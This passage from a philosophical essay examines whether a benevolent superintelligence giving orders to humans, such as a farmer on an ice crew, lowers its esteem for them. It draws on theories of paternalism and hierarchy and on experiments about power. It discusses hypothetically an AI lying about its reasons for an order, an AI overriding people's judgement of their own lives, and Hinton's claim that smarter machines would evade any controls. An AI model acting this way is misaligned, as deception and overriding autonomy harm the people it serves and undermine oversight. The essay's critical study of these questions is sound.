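Many philosophers think that an order like the one about the crew is insulting even if it makes the farmer better off. Seana Shiffrin, whom Cornell quotes, writes that paternalism "delivers a special sort of insult to competent, autonomous agents." On her account, people are paternalistic when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's, because they think their own is better. They need not be acting for that person's benefit. If the farmer wanted to give her spare water to a neighbour, and the machine stopped her because it knew of a needier one, Shiffrin could call that paternalism, since the water was hers to give.

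Jonathan Quong locates the problem with paternalism in the judgement behind it. As *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner 2024) sets out Quong's argument, someone who acts paternalistically makes a negative judgement about another person's rationality, willpower or control of her emotions. That judgement either denies that she has equal moral status or diminishes her status. Both are wrong, so paternalism is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

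Turner accepts that paternalism involves a negative judgement, but he denies that it is a judgement about moral status. Nobody thinks that equal status requires people to be equally good at making choices. Someone can have an ability and still make mistakes in using it, as a good driver does when misjudging a corner. It is also hard to see how holding the judgement could be wrong in itself if it rests on good evidence. Quong could reply that we should treat people as if they reasoned equally well, but Turner doubts that respect for equal status could require an obvious fiction. Volberg (2015) also objects to Quong's account in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, arguing that the account would make impossible demands on us.

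Turner concedes a risk to social status. If neighbours see the farmer treated as someone who can't look after herself, they may start to think she deserves less consideration. They would be wrong about her moral status, but her social status would still fall, because it consists of their opinions.

Cornell thinks a paternalistic act is insulting because of what it expresses, whatever the person doing it believes or intends. It implies that he knows better than someone else about a matter that is normally hers to control. Even giving people information can insult them in this way. Cornell's example is politely telling everyone in the queue at a McDonald's what is in their food.

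Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, denies that paternalism carries any special insult and regards it as one form of a lack of recognition respect. If this is right, a paternalist may fail to respect someone's right to decide while admiring nearly everything else about her. For example, a theatre director may have someone hide his leading actress's cigarettes even though he thinks she is a genius.

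### Whether it helps that the judgement is true of everyone

A superintelligence accused of insulting humans might reply that its judgement of them is true and applies to every human. Both points weaken the accusation a little.

Cornell says that truth is not a complete defence against a charge of insult. A stranger who tells you that you dress badly may be right and still insult you. Respect sometimes means overlooking a person's failings, or at least not mentioning them, as nobody would mention a stain on the Queen's dress to her. But Cornell thinks that people can also be too proud. Everyone makes mistakes about their own good, so someone who treats every correction as an attack lacks humility. A wife who occasionally makes her husband eat vegetables implies that he has a weakness for cake, but she can still think him her equal. Cornell says that paternalism becomes objectionable when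 it begins to imply "wholesale superiority".

A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at nearly everything, but the farmer can know this without every order implying it. An order about a single dangerous job implies only that she has misjudged that job. If the machine also gave her orders about her bedtime, her friends and her breakfast, she could fairly conclude that it didn't trust her with anything. So what its orders imply about her depends on their number and range, as well as on how far its abilities exceed hers.

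Applying the judgement to everyone does help, because then it doesn't rank the farmer below her neighbours. Cornell thinks paternalism is more likely to insult people when it singles them out, especially if they are already disadvantaged. His example is the will in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, under which Dorothea loses her inheritance if she marries Will Ladislaw. Nobody forbids her to marry him, but the clause injures them both because it names him.

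A superintelligence can't honestly include itself when it says that nobody is good at judging risk. A policymaker who says that we are all irrational, as defenders of paternalism often do, is admitting a fault of his own. Cornell similarly says that interference with someone's smoking is easier to take from a friend who also smokes. The superintelligence's judgement would treat humans as equals of one another but rank them all below the machine.

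Turner argues that the state is the wrong kind of thing to compare oneself with, so a citizen whom it makes wear a seat belt needn't feel that anyone has claimed to be her superior. He thinks this makes paternalism easier to accept from the state than from an acquaintance, provided that officials who think they can do better for people don't also think they are better than them. A superintelligence might be like the state in this respect, since few people would think of competing with it. But it would also be a single agent that knew the farmer well and talked to her every week, which would make it more like an acquaintance.

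The superintelligence would also know enough about each person to choose between individual orders and general rules, a choice that governments seldom have. Suppose 40 people work on the ice crew, and the superintelligence can tell that 4 of them are too slow on their feet to do it safely. It could order those 4 to stop, or it could forbid the work to everyone and leave it to machines. Quong thinks general rules are disrespectful because they ignore differences between people, and here a general rule would take the job from 36 people who are good at it. Turner thinks general rules are more respectful because they don't stigmatise anyone. If the superintelligence orders only the 4 to stop, everyone in the valley will know who they are. It might do better to tell them privately what it has noticed and let them decide.

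The machine could also make its orders sound less insulting by giving other reasons for them. Cornell describes a park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect delicate lichens. If climbers have recently had accidents there, Cornell thinks they can plausibly call the ban paternalistic, even though the ranger never considered their safety. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, replies that the climbers have merely misunderstood her. He adds that if Cornell were right, a government could remove the objection to a paternalistic policy through good public relations. It might ban smoking in public places for smokers' own good, say that it was protecting other people, and be believed because it had rarely interfered before. On Cornell's theory the ban wouldn't be paternalistic, which Turner finds implausible.

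A superintelligence would presumably be good at hiding its opinion of someone's judgement behind a false reason. If it falsely told the farmer that the ice crew had to stop because fish were spawning below the dam, she would go home without feeling insulted. But it would have lied to her, and its opinion of her judgement would not have changed. Cornell's theory helps to predict what she and her neighbours would take an order to mean. To find out whether the superintelligence esteems her less, we need to know its actual reason for the order.

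### Which orders leave esteem intact

On the question of esteem, the orders come out as follows:

| Reason for the order | What the superintelligence must believe about the farmer | Can its esteem for her be undiminished? |
|---|---|---|
| To choose one of several good plans | Nothing in particular | Yes |
| To protect other people | She could harm them, as anyone could | Yes |
| To warn her when there is no time to explain | She lacks a fact | Yes |
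| To use knowledge that she couldn't understand | Her understanding is limited | Yes, except for her grasp of that subject |
| To make up for weak will | She won't do what she thinks best | Yes if she asked for the order; if not, it rates her self-control lower |
| To override her view of her own good | She is a worse judge of her own life than it is | No |

The superintelligence could have a low opinion of someone's self-control or understanding of groundwater and still think highly of the person, just as an editor can nag a novelist about missed deadlines and still admire the novels. The ability to judge what makes one's own life worth living is more central to how adults see themselves and one another. If the superintelligence thought the farmer incompetent at this, it would look down on her in an important respect, even if it admired her courage on the ice, though it need not feel contempt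 for her as a person.

The machine would think just as poorly of the farmer's judgement if it kept its opinion to itself and let her go on working on the dam, so the order isn't what lowers its esteem for her. But by ordering her off the crew, it refuses to let her judgement settle a question about her own life. Begon describes a view on which this refusal is the real wrong in paternalism. On this view, we may have good grounds to distrust someone's choices, but their autonomy gives us a reason not to act on that distrust. A superintelligence that accepted this would not order the farmer off the crew, even if it was sure she was wrong.

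### The referee and the trustee

In some human roles, people are already controlled or commanded and still held in high esteem. Cornell recalls an example from a newspaper's account of the worst refereeing errors at the 2010 World Cup. The Brazilian player Kaká playfully nudged an opponent in the ribs, and the opponent fell over clutching his face. The referee sent Kaká off. Kaká had won the award for the world's best player in 2007, but he went, and nobody thought the referee was claiming to be the better footballer.

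Players need a referee because each side tends to see fouls in its own favour and the match can't stop for a debate. This implies that players aren't impartial about their own matches, but nobody is ashamed of that, and even judges don't hear their own cases. The superintelligence could referee when the farmer and her neighbour disagreed about who had taken Thursday's water. It couldn't when the district and the superintelligence's own computers both wanted the dam's electricity, because it would be a party to the dispute. A referee also has no authority over how players spend their evenings, so the role doesn't justify the order about the ice crew.

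A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, and whether this implies a low opinion of the beneficiary depends on why the trust exists. The trustees of a pension fund may act for thousands of surgeons and judges, who are competent but have other things to do. A minister who puts her shares in a blind trust gives up control because knowing what she owned could influence her decisions in office. But a father who thinks his son would waste money may set up a "spendthrift trust", which pays the son an allowance and keeps the capital out of the son's reach.

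If the superintelligence held the farmer's water behind the dam until April, it could be like any of these trustees. To tell which, she would need to know whether every farm had such an arrangement and whether she had asked for hers. Trustees mostly control property and don't give orders to its owners, so they are a better model for running the dam than for telling people what to do. English law lets the beneficiaries of many trusts end them early if they are all adults of sound mind and all agree. A similar rule for the valley would show that the superintelligence held the water for people who could manage without its help.

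### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that people would fail if they tried to keep much more intelligent machines submissive, because the machines would find ways around any controls. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he said he didn't know how. He expected that most superintelligent AIs with this instinct would choose to keep it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

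A mother can rate her baby's abilities very low and still give him great affection and high standing. She knows that he can't feed himself, and she gets up at three in the morning because he is hungry. Nobody would call her low opinion contempt. But the case shows less about command. The baby's crying strongly affects what his mother does, yet he has no say in whether he gets a vaccination. She doesn't command him either, since a three-month-old can't follow an order, so she picks him up instead.

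A mother starts giving her child orders once he is old enough to understand "Don't touch the stove." Such orders don't insult a toddler, partly because he has hardly any considered view about stoves for her to override. The farmer does have a considered view about the ice crew, and she would still be an adult with her own reasons even if the superintelligence's abilities exceeded hers by more than a mother's exceed her baby's. Cornell adds that one can be too condescending even to a child. A good mother also gives fewer orders each year as her child grows up, whereas the farmer would never catch up with the superintelligence.

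Earp and colleagues give another reason to be careful with such comparisons. They sort what people do for one another in relationships into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating, and ask whether the norms of human relationships should apply when an AI takes one of the roles. An AI doesn't tire, so in the role of a mother it would stay patient even in the middle of the night. But the company that provides the AI also shapes how it treats people, so an order that sounded like maternal concern might instead reflect company policy.

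Several people in the field replied to Hinton within days. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that he had framed the issue wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, thought building collaborative relationships between people and AI would be wiser than trying to instil human values in the machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, which is to design AI so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within built-in limits such as empathy and submission to humans.

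In LeCun's version, humans would still give the orders. They could do so without thinking poorly of the machine, just as a client can tell an architect how many bedrooms she wants without doubting his skill. But this relies on the machine's submission, which Hinton expects to fail. The collaborators in Shear's version would still need shared plans and warnings, so they might still give one another orders, but they would have little use for orders that override someone's view of her own life.

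Li's objection bears most directly on esteem. Hinton could answer that he was trying to keep people alive, and that dignity matters little if they die. But his proposal needs only the mother's devotion, and mothers don't lose this when their children grow up. A woman of seventy may love her forty-year-old daughter as much as ever, and may even be the better judge of risk. If the daughter wants to clear ice from a dam, her mother can tell her it's a terrible idea and then lend her a warmer coat. Developers who wanted to copy maternal care would have to decide whether to copy a mother's care for a young child or for an adult.

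## How one kind of hierarchy leads to another

Two kinds of hierarchy can be separate in principle and still cause each other, as drinking and debt can. An order to water on Tuesdays implies nothing bad about the farmer, but after ten years of giving her orders, the machine might think less of her, and so might her neighbours. This matters because the council might let the machine run the gates, believing it could prevent every other kind of hierarchy.

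### Rousseau's sequence

Anderson takes from Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755) a sequence in which esteem leads to standing, and standing to a kind of authority, such as being able to demand an apology or a share of the meat. None of this is unequal yet. In Rousseau's early villages, people compete at singing and dancing, and some are better than others, but they all treat one another with civility because anyone they slighted would fight.

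Inequality begins with farming and metalworking. Families now need things they can't make themselves, so they trade, and small differences in skill and luck grow into large differences in wealth. People begin to admire wealth itself, which creates a hierarchy of esteem. The interests of the rich then start to count for more, which creates a hierarchy of standing. Once a few families own all the land, everyone else has to work for them, and the rich "taste the pleasure of command" for the first time. Finally, the rich persuade the poor, who own nothing, to accept a state that will protect everybody's property.

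Anderson reads Rousseau's account as a simplified model rather than as history. His first humans live alone and care about nobody, which she calls absurd, but she compares his method to that of physicists who leave out friction and then add it back to see what it does. On this reading, the wish for recognition produces lasting hierarchy only if people also admire things that a few families can monopolise and pass on.

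A superintelligence doesn't fit this account. Hobbes thought nobody was strong or clever enough to subdue other people without help. Anderson likewise thinks that those at the top never owe their position to natural superiority, and that they have to join forces, monopolise something others need, and spread a justification for their position. A superintelligence might need neither allies nor a justification. It could start with the power that Rousseau's landowners took several stages to acquire, so for the valley it matters more whether power also leads back to esteem and standing.

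Adam Smith thought that high rank makes people admire and serve those who hold it. As Anderson explains his view, we sympathise with people by imagining ourselves in their place, and it is more pleasant to imagine being a duke than a beggar. We therefore dwell on the duke's life and exaggerate his happiness, which helps to explain why people are so eager to serve their superiors. We also admire his merits more than the same merits in a poor man. It is harder to daydream about being a machine that runs a dam, so this kind of sympathy may not make people much more inclined to admire or serve the superintelligence. It might have more effect on how they treat the chair of the council, whom everyone would see talking to the superintelligence.

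Low esteem can also lead to control, which can then make the low esteem look deserved. If a reputation for incompetence keeps a group out of skilled jobs, its members get little practice. Anderson points out that hierarchical societies hide how evenly talent is spread, because they give education, food and leisure mainly to those at the top. If the valley decided that farmers were bad at watering and stopped teaching them, the farmers would get worse at it.

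### Hunters, pigs and separate spheres

Some societies break these links on purpose. According to Anderson, who draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, nomadic hunter-gatherers limit each kind of inequality. They protect standing by sharing meat and letting every adult speak, and they let nobody give the band orders. They also limit esteem by disparaging a fine animal when a hunter brings one home, so that he doesn't start to think he is entitled to command them. Some bands require each hunter to use a weapon somebody else made, so that the maker gets part of the credit.

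These customs are backed by the threat that the whole band will turn on a bully. People could not credibly threaten a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to restrain it. They could still decline to flatter it and could play down its achievements, for example by responding to a perfect forecast with a minor complaint about its presentation.

Many farming and herding tribes let people compete for esteem but limit what they can do with it. A man known for eloquence still has to persuade the others, and someone who does well with his animals has to hold feasts or pay for public works.

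Generosity needs limits as well. Among the Enga of New Guinea, ambitious men gained esteem partly through gifts, but in one ritual exchange everyone had to give exactly one pig and receive exactly one. The nearby Melpa had no such rule. Their leading men gave rivals more pigs than they could repay, and people too poor to give anything back became "rubbish men", whom the leaders could command as servants.

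This example is awkward for a benevolent superintelligence, because it would give the valley a great deal that nobody could repay. People could feel lowered by the debt even if the superintelligence had no wish to outdo anyone. It would help if they saw its work as a public service, like a sewer system, which doesn't humble people because they think of it as theirs. It would also help if the superintelligence really needed something from them, such as the farmer's knowledge of her own soil.

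Michael Walzer's theory of justice limits what people can gain from any one advantage. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that different goods call for different principles, so medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified. A shopkeeper may become richer than his neighbours, but his money shouldn't buy him a shorter wait at the hospital or a seat on the council. Walzer calls a good "dominant" if having it brings people most other goods. He worries more about dominance than about one person holding most of a single good.

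Sweden once allowed the kind of conversion he objects to. Anderson notes that in the late nineteenth century the country gave people votes roughly in proportion to their wealth and let companies vote in municipal elections. The Social Democrats won a much more equal franchise and then a more equal economy, and Sweden became one of the most egalitarian states in the world without changing how it produced things.

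A small calculation shows why it helps to block a conversion. Suppose someone starts with a lead of 10 points in power. Each point of power brings *a* points of esteem, and each point of esteem brings *b* further points of power. The lead in power then grows to

10 + 10ab + 10(ab)² + … = 10 / (1 − ab),

provided that ab is less than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the lead ends up at about 13. If both are 0.9, it ends up at about 53. But if *b* is 0, it stays at 10, however much esteem the power brings. The numbers are invented, but in any loop like this, blocking one direction is enough to stop the spiral. People in the valley could hardly help admiring a machine that kept their lights on. They could make it a rule that doing well with the dam was no reason to give it the schools.

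Walzer's theory has more trouble with a machine that would win in every sphere on merit. It wouldn't have to use its success with water to get a post at the hospital, because it would also be the best doctor. Walzer thought it unlikely that the same people would succeed most in every sphere, but he admitted that if they did, it would be strong evidence against the possibility of a society of equals.

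### What power does to those who hold it

Rules can stop a council from handing over the schools, but they have less effect on what people come to think of one another. Some of the remaining causes operate in the mind of the superior, and others in the minds of subordinates or onlookers. The difference matters because the superintelligence's benevolence doesn't by itself change anyone else's habits.

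The best-known experiment on superiors is David Kipnis's "Does Power Corrupt?" (1972), which MacLellan (2013) describes in an undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* Twenty-eight business students supervised unseen workers, whom Kipnis had invented and whose output he had fixed in advance. Half the students could raise or cut pay and transfer people, and the other half could only persuade. Those with the powers made 198 attempts to influence the workers and used persuasion alone in 32.

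Afterwards, the students with powers rated the workers lower, and the lowest ratings came from those who had tried most often to influence them. The students with powers were also more likely to put the workers' effort down to something external, such as pay. A supervisor who threatens to cut someone's pay and then sees good work may credit the threat. Only 35 per cent of the students with powers wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 per cent of those without.

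The experiment was very small. In groups of 14, those percentages correspond to 5 students and 11, and a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in twenty. MacLellan couldn't find a published replication, so he ran a pilot with students of business and international development. Those who had powers hardly used them, so the pilot couldn't test what using power does to people. The students' ratings of the workers showed no obvious difference, but with only 28 attempts at influence in total, the pilot can't refute Kipnis.

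Other research gives his conclusion more support. A 1998 meta-analysis by Georgesen and Harris combined studies of performance ratings and found that people with more power tended to rate others lower and themselves higher. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on two experiments with about 300 students at the University of Colorado Boulder. In one, "assistants" listed the strengths and weaknesses of job applicants and "managers" decided whom to hire. Those with power tended to see those without it as less fully human. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the result can't be explained by power attracting a certain kind of person.

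But power doesn't always have this effect. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) had people play powerful or powerless roles in an email exchange, with the powerful making the decisions. In two of their three studies, the powerful were better at telling the others apart as individuals. The third showed that they could lose this advantage when a task made them feel responsible to the organisation instead of the people in it. *Power, status, and hierarchy*, van Kleef and Cheng's (2020) overview of recent research, likewise reports that people who think of power as a responsibility read others more accurately.

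The effects of power seem to depend a good deal on the motives of the person who has it. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, cite a 2001 paper by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh as evidence that power does not always have negative consequences. MacLellan describes one of that paper's experiments, in which students divided work between themselves and absent people. Students who thought of relationships as exchanges gave the absent people more of the work, while those who cared more about other people's needs took more of it themselves. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over others from control over one's own life, and attributes the antisocial effects only to the first.

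A benevolent superintelligence would presumably be like the students who took on more work. It could also avoid the mistake about causes that Kipnis described, since it would be good at working out why the barley had grown. And it wouldn't have to neglect anyone for lack of time, as a manager with three hundred staff might.

A benevolent agent can still be vain. Anderson describes St Catherine of Siena, who nursed the sick in the fourteenth century. The smell of a patient's tumour made her vomit, and she took this as a failure of humility, so she began drinking her patients' pus. This won her disciples and opportunities to lecture popes, but her patients suspected her of vanity. She did look after them, but she also seems to have wanted people to admire her for it. The builders of a superintelligence would therefore have to leave out the wish for admiration as well as put in goodwill. This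 should at least be possible, since a superintelligence wouldn't need to want admiration to do a job such as running a dam.

Even a machine without vanity could come to underrate the people it commands, because it would no longer see them make their own decisions. Suppose the farmer picked the right watering date 60 times in 100 before the machine started giving her orders. She may since have learned enough from its dates to score 80, but the machine's latest evidence is still the 60. It could acknowledge that it no longer knows how good her judgment is, or test her judgment by leaving one field entirely to her. If she has forgotten how to judge the soil, though, her score may have fallen to 50, and a lower rating would then be accurate.

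### Deference from below

People can also raise someone above themselves without being pressured to. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy and equality* (Cheng, 2020) reviews evidence that humans gain rank in two main ways. People defer to a dominant person out of fear, as when a bully always gets the best seat. They defer freely to a prestigious person because they value her skill or knowledge and want to learn from her.

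Influence based on prestige lasts longer than influence based on dominance. Cheng describes research that followed student project teams for four months. Dominant members had a lot of influence when the teams first met, but by the fourth week it had declined sharply or disappeared, even though they were still seen as dominant. Prestigious members became more influential over the four months. Cheng suggests that humans have evolved to resist bullies and tolerate prestige, but that explanation is harder to test than the pattern. The pattern also may not hold in a valley that depends on one machine, which is very different from a small team of students.

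A superintelligence could have both dominance and prestige, since it could control access to what people need and also know more than anyone. People would have little reason to fear a benevolent one and many reasons to admire it, so most of their deference would probably come from prestige. That is better than deference from fear, but people seldom form coalitions against prestigious individuals as they do against dominant ones. The exceptions are when they think the prestige is undeserved or see no benefit from it, and neither would apply to a superintelligence that gave excellent advice for free.

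Prestige also spreads from one subject to another. According to Cheng, people copy the beliefs and values of prestigious individuals even on matters outside those individuals' expertise. The farmer who asks the superintelligence about barley might later ask it how to vote. Modesty wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because prestigious people tend to be humble and generous, and generosity raises their prestige further. If the superintelligence refused to recommend a candidate, some of its admirers would probably think even better of it.

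People defer to others partly to get something in return. They give a skilled hunter respect and favours, for example, so that he will let them stay close and learn. If a superintelligence would help them anyway, they would gain nothing by deferring to it. They might still do so out of habit, though, if admiration comes from an emotion rather than a calculation.

Self-doubt can then turn low esteem into authority for the machine. After years of following the machine's watering dates, the farmer may stop trusting her own judgment about drainage too, though she was always good at it. She asks for instructions and gets them, and she takes this as proof that she needed them. The superintelligence could interrupt this by telling her that her own drainage plan was fine.

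Deference could also affect how well the machine served the farmer's interests. In van Kleef and Cheng's overview, people of lower rank tend to adapt the emotions they show to the situation, while people of higher rank express theirs more freely. If the farmer always sounds content when she talks to the machine, it has less evidence of how much a dry field would harm her. It would probably be better than a human boss at noticing that she was holding back, but it might still find it hard to tell whether she minded a little or a lot.

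### What other people infer

A newcomer to the valley who saw a machine giving the farmer orders might conclude that the machine was good at its job and that the farmer was worth less. In a 2008 review, Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky argued that power and status reinforce each other. (Psychologists use "status" to mean the respect and admiration someone gets, which is close to esteem.) People tend to assume that whoever is in charge is good at it, and they give more resources and more say to those they respect. The newcomer would be right about a superintelligence's ability, but would have weaker grounds for the conclusion about the farmer's worth.

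*Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people draw that conclusion about workers with a machine for a boss. In the first of its five preregistered studies, 229 full-time US workers rated the status their jobs gave them on a scale from 1 to 7. They then rated it again while imagining that an AI had replaced their boss, and the average fell from 5.14 to 4.67, about a third of a standard deviation.

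Those workers were guessing what other people would think. In the fourth study, 802 participants imagined that either they or a colleague had taken a remote job managing data. Those who rated a colleague gave an average of 4.32 if the manager was human and 3.84 if it was an algorithm. This comes closer to showing what onlookers think, though the colleague was imaginary.

The fifth study separated the boss's identity from its behaviour. Jago and colleagues asked 202 people to invent a name for a coffee shop. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, commented on each person's first attempt, asked for a better one and marked it out of 50. Some participants believed their manager was a person, and the others knew it was an algorithm. Those who knew thought the company had a lower opinion of them, again by about a third of a standard deviation. After the task, the two groups no longer differed clearly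 in how much they trusted their manager, but the gap in perceived status was as wide as before. Since GPT-3 managed everyone in the same way, treating people more politely would not have closed the gap.

Jago and colleagues think people assume that algorithms can manage only simple work, so anyone an algorithm manages must be doing simple work. Participants rated the same job as less complex when an algorithm was in charge. But the researchers acknowledge that the data would also fit the reverse order, in which people first see the worker as low in status and then see the job as simple. The evidence was also uneven, as the difference in status fell just short of statistical significance in the third study, which had 203 people.

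This effect might be smaller for a superintelligence, because few people would assume it could manage only simple work. Jago and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker for very sophisticated algorithms and for obviously difficult jobs, such as medicine. They also ran the coffee-shop study before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people may judge machine managers differently now. But onlookers could form the same low opinion for another reason. If a superintelligence told a surgeon where to make every cut, people would still think surgery was difficult, but they might question how much the surgeon contributed.

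Not everyone is worse off under a machine. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes earlier research on motivation as contradictory. In some experiments, AI managers made people less motivated, because workers thought a machine couldn't treat them with respect or empathy. In others, people became more productive, particularly if they valued the machine's impartiality and expected a human manager to be biased. These findings concern motivation, not status, but a farmer whom council officials had snubbed for years might have more self-respect under a machine that didn't share their prejudice.

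The superintelligence's human staff could be a bigger problem than the superintelligence itself. In a 2012 experiment, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky gave some students a respected role as an "idea producer" and others a lowlier role as a "worker". Some of the students could also decide what a partner had to do to enter a prize draw, with options that included demeaning tasks such as barking like a dog. Students with this power but a lowly role chose the most demeaning tasks. According to Gizmodo's *A Little Power Corrupts Way More Than Absolute Control*, the researchers' explanation is that low status feels demeaning or threatening, and power lets people act on how they feel. In a 2016 paper led by Eric Anicich, the same group found that people with power but little status also get into more conflict with others.

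A superintelligence could easily put people in that position. Suppose a clerk issues water permits that the superintelligence has approved. He can keep a farmer waiting for a week, but everyone sees him as the machine's errand boy. If these experiments are a guide, he may treat the farmer badly as a result. The superintelligence could send the permits itself, but then there would be one fewer job for people. It might do better to leave the clerk some decisions that need judgement, such as which farms to visit after a storm, so that people have a reason to respect him.
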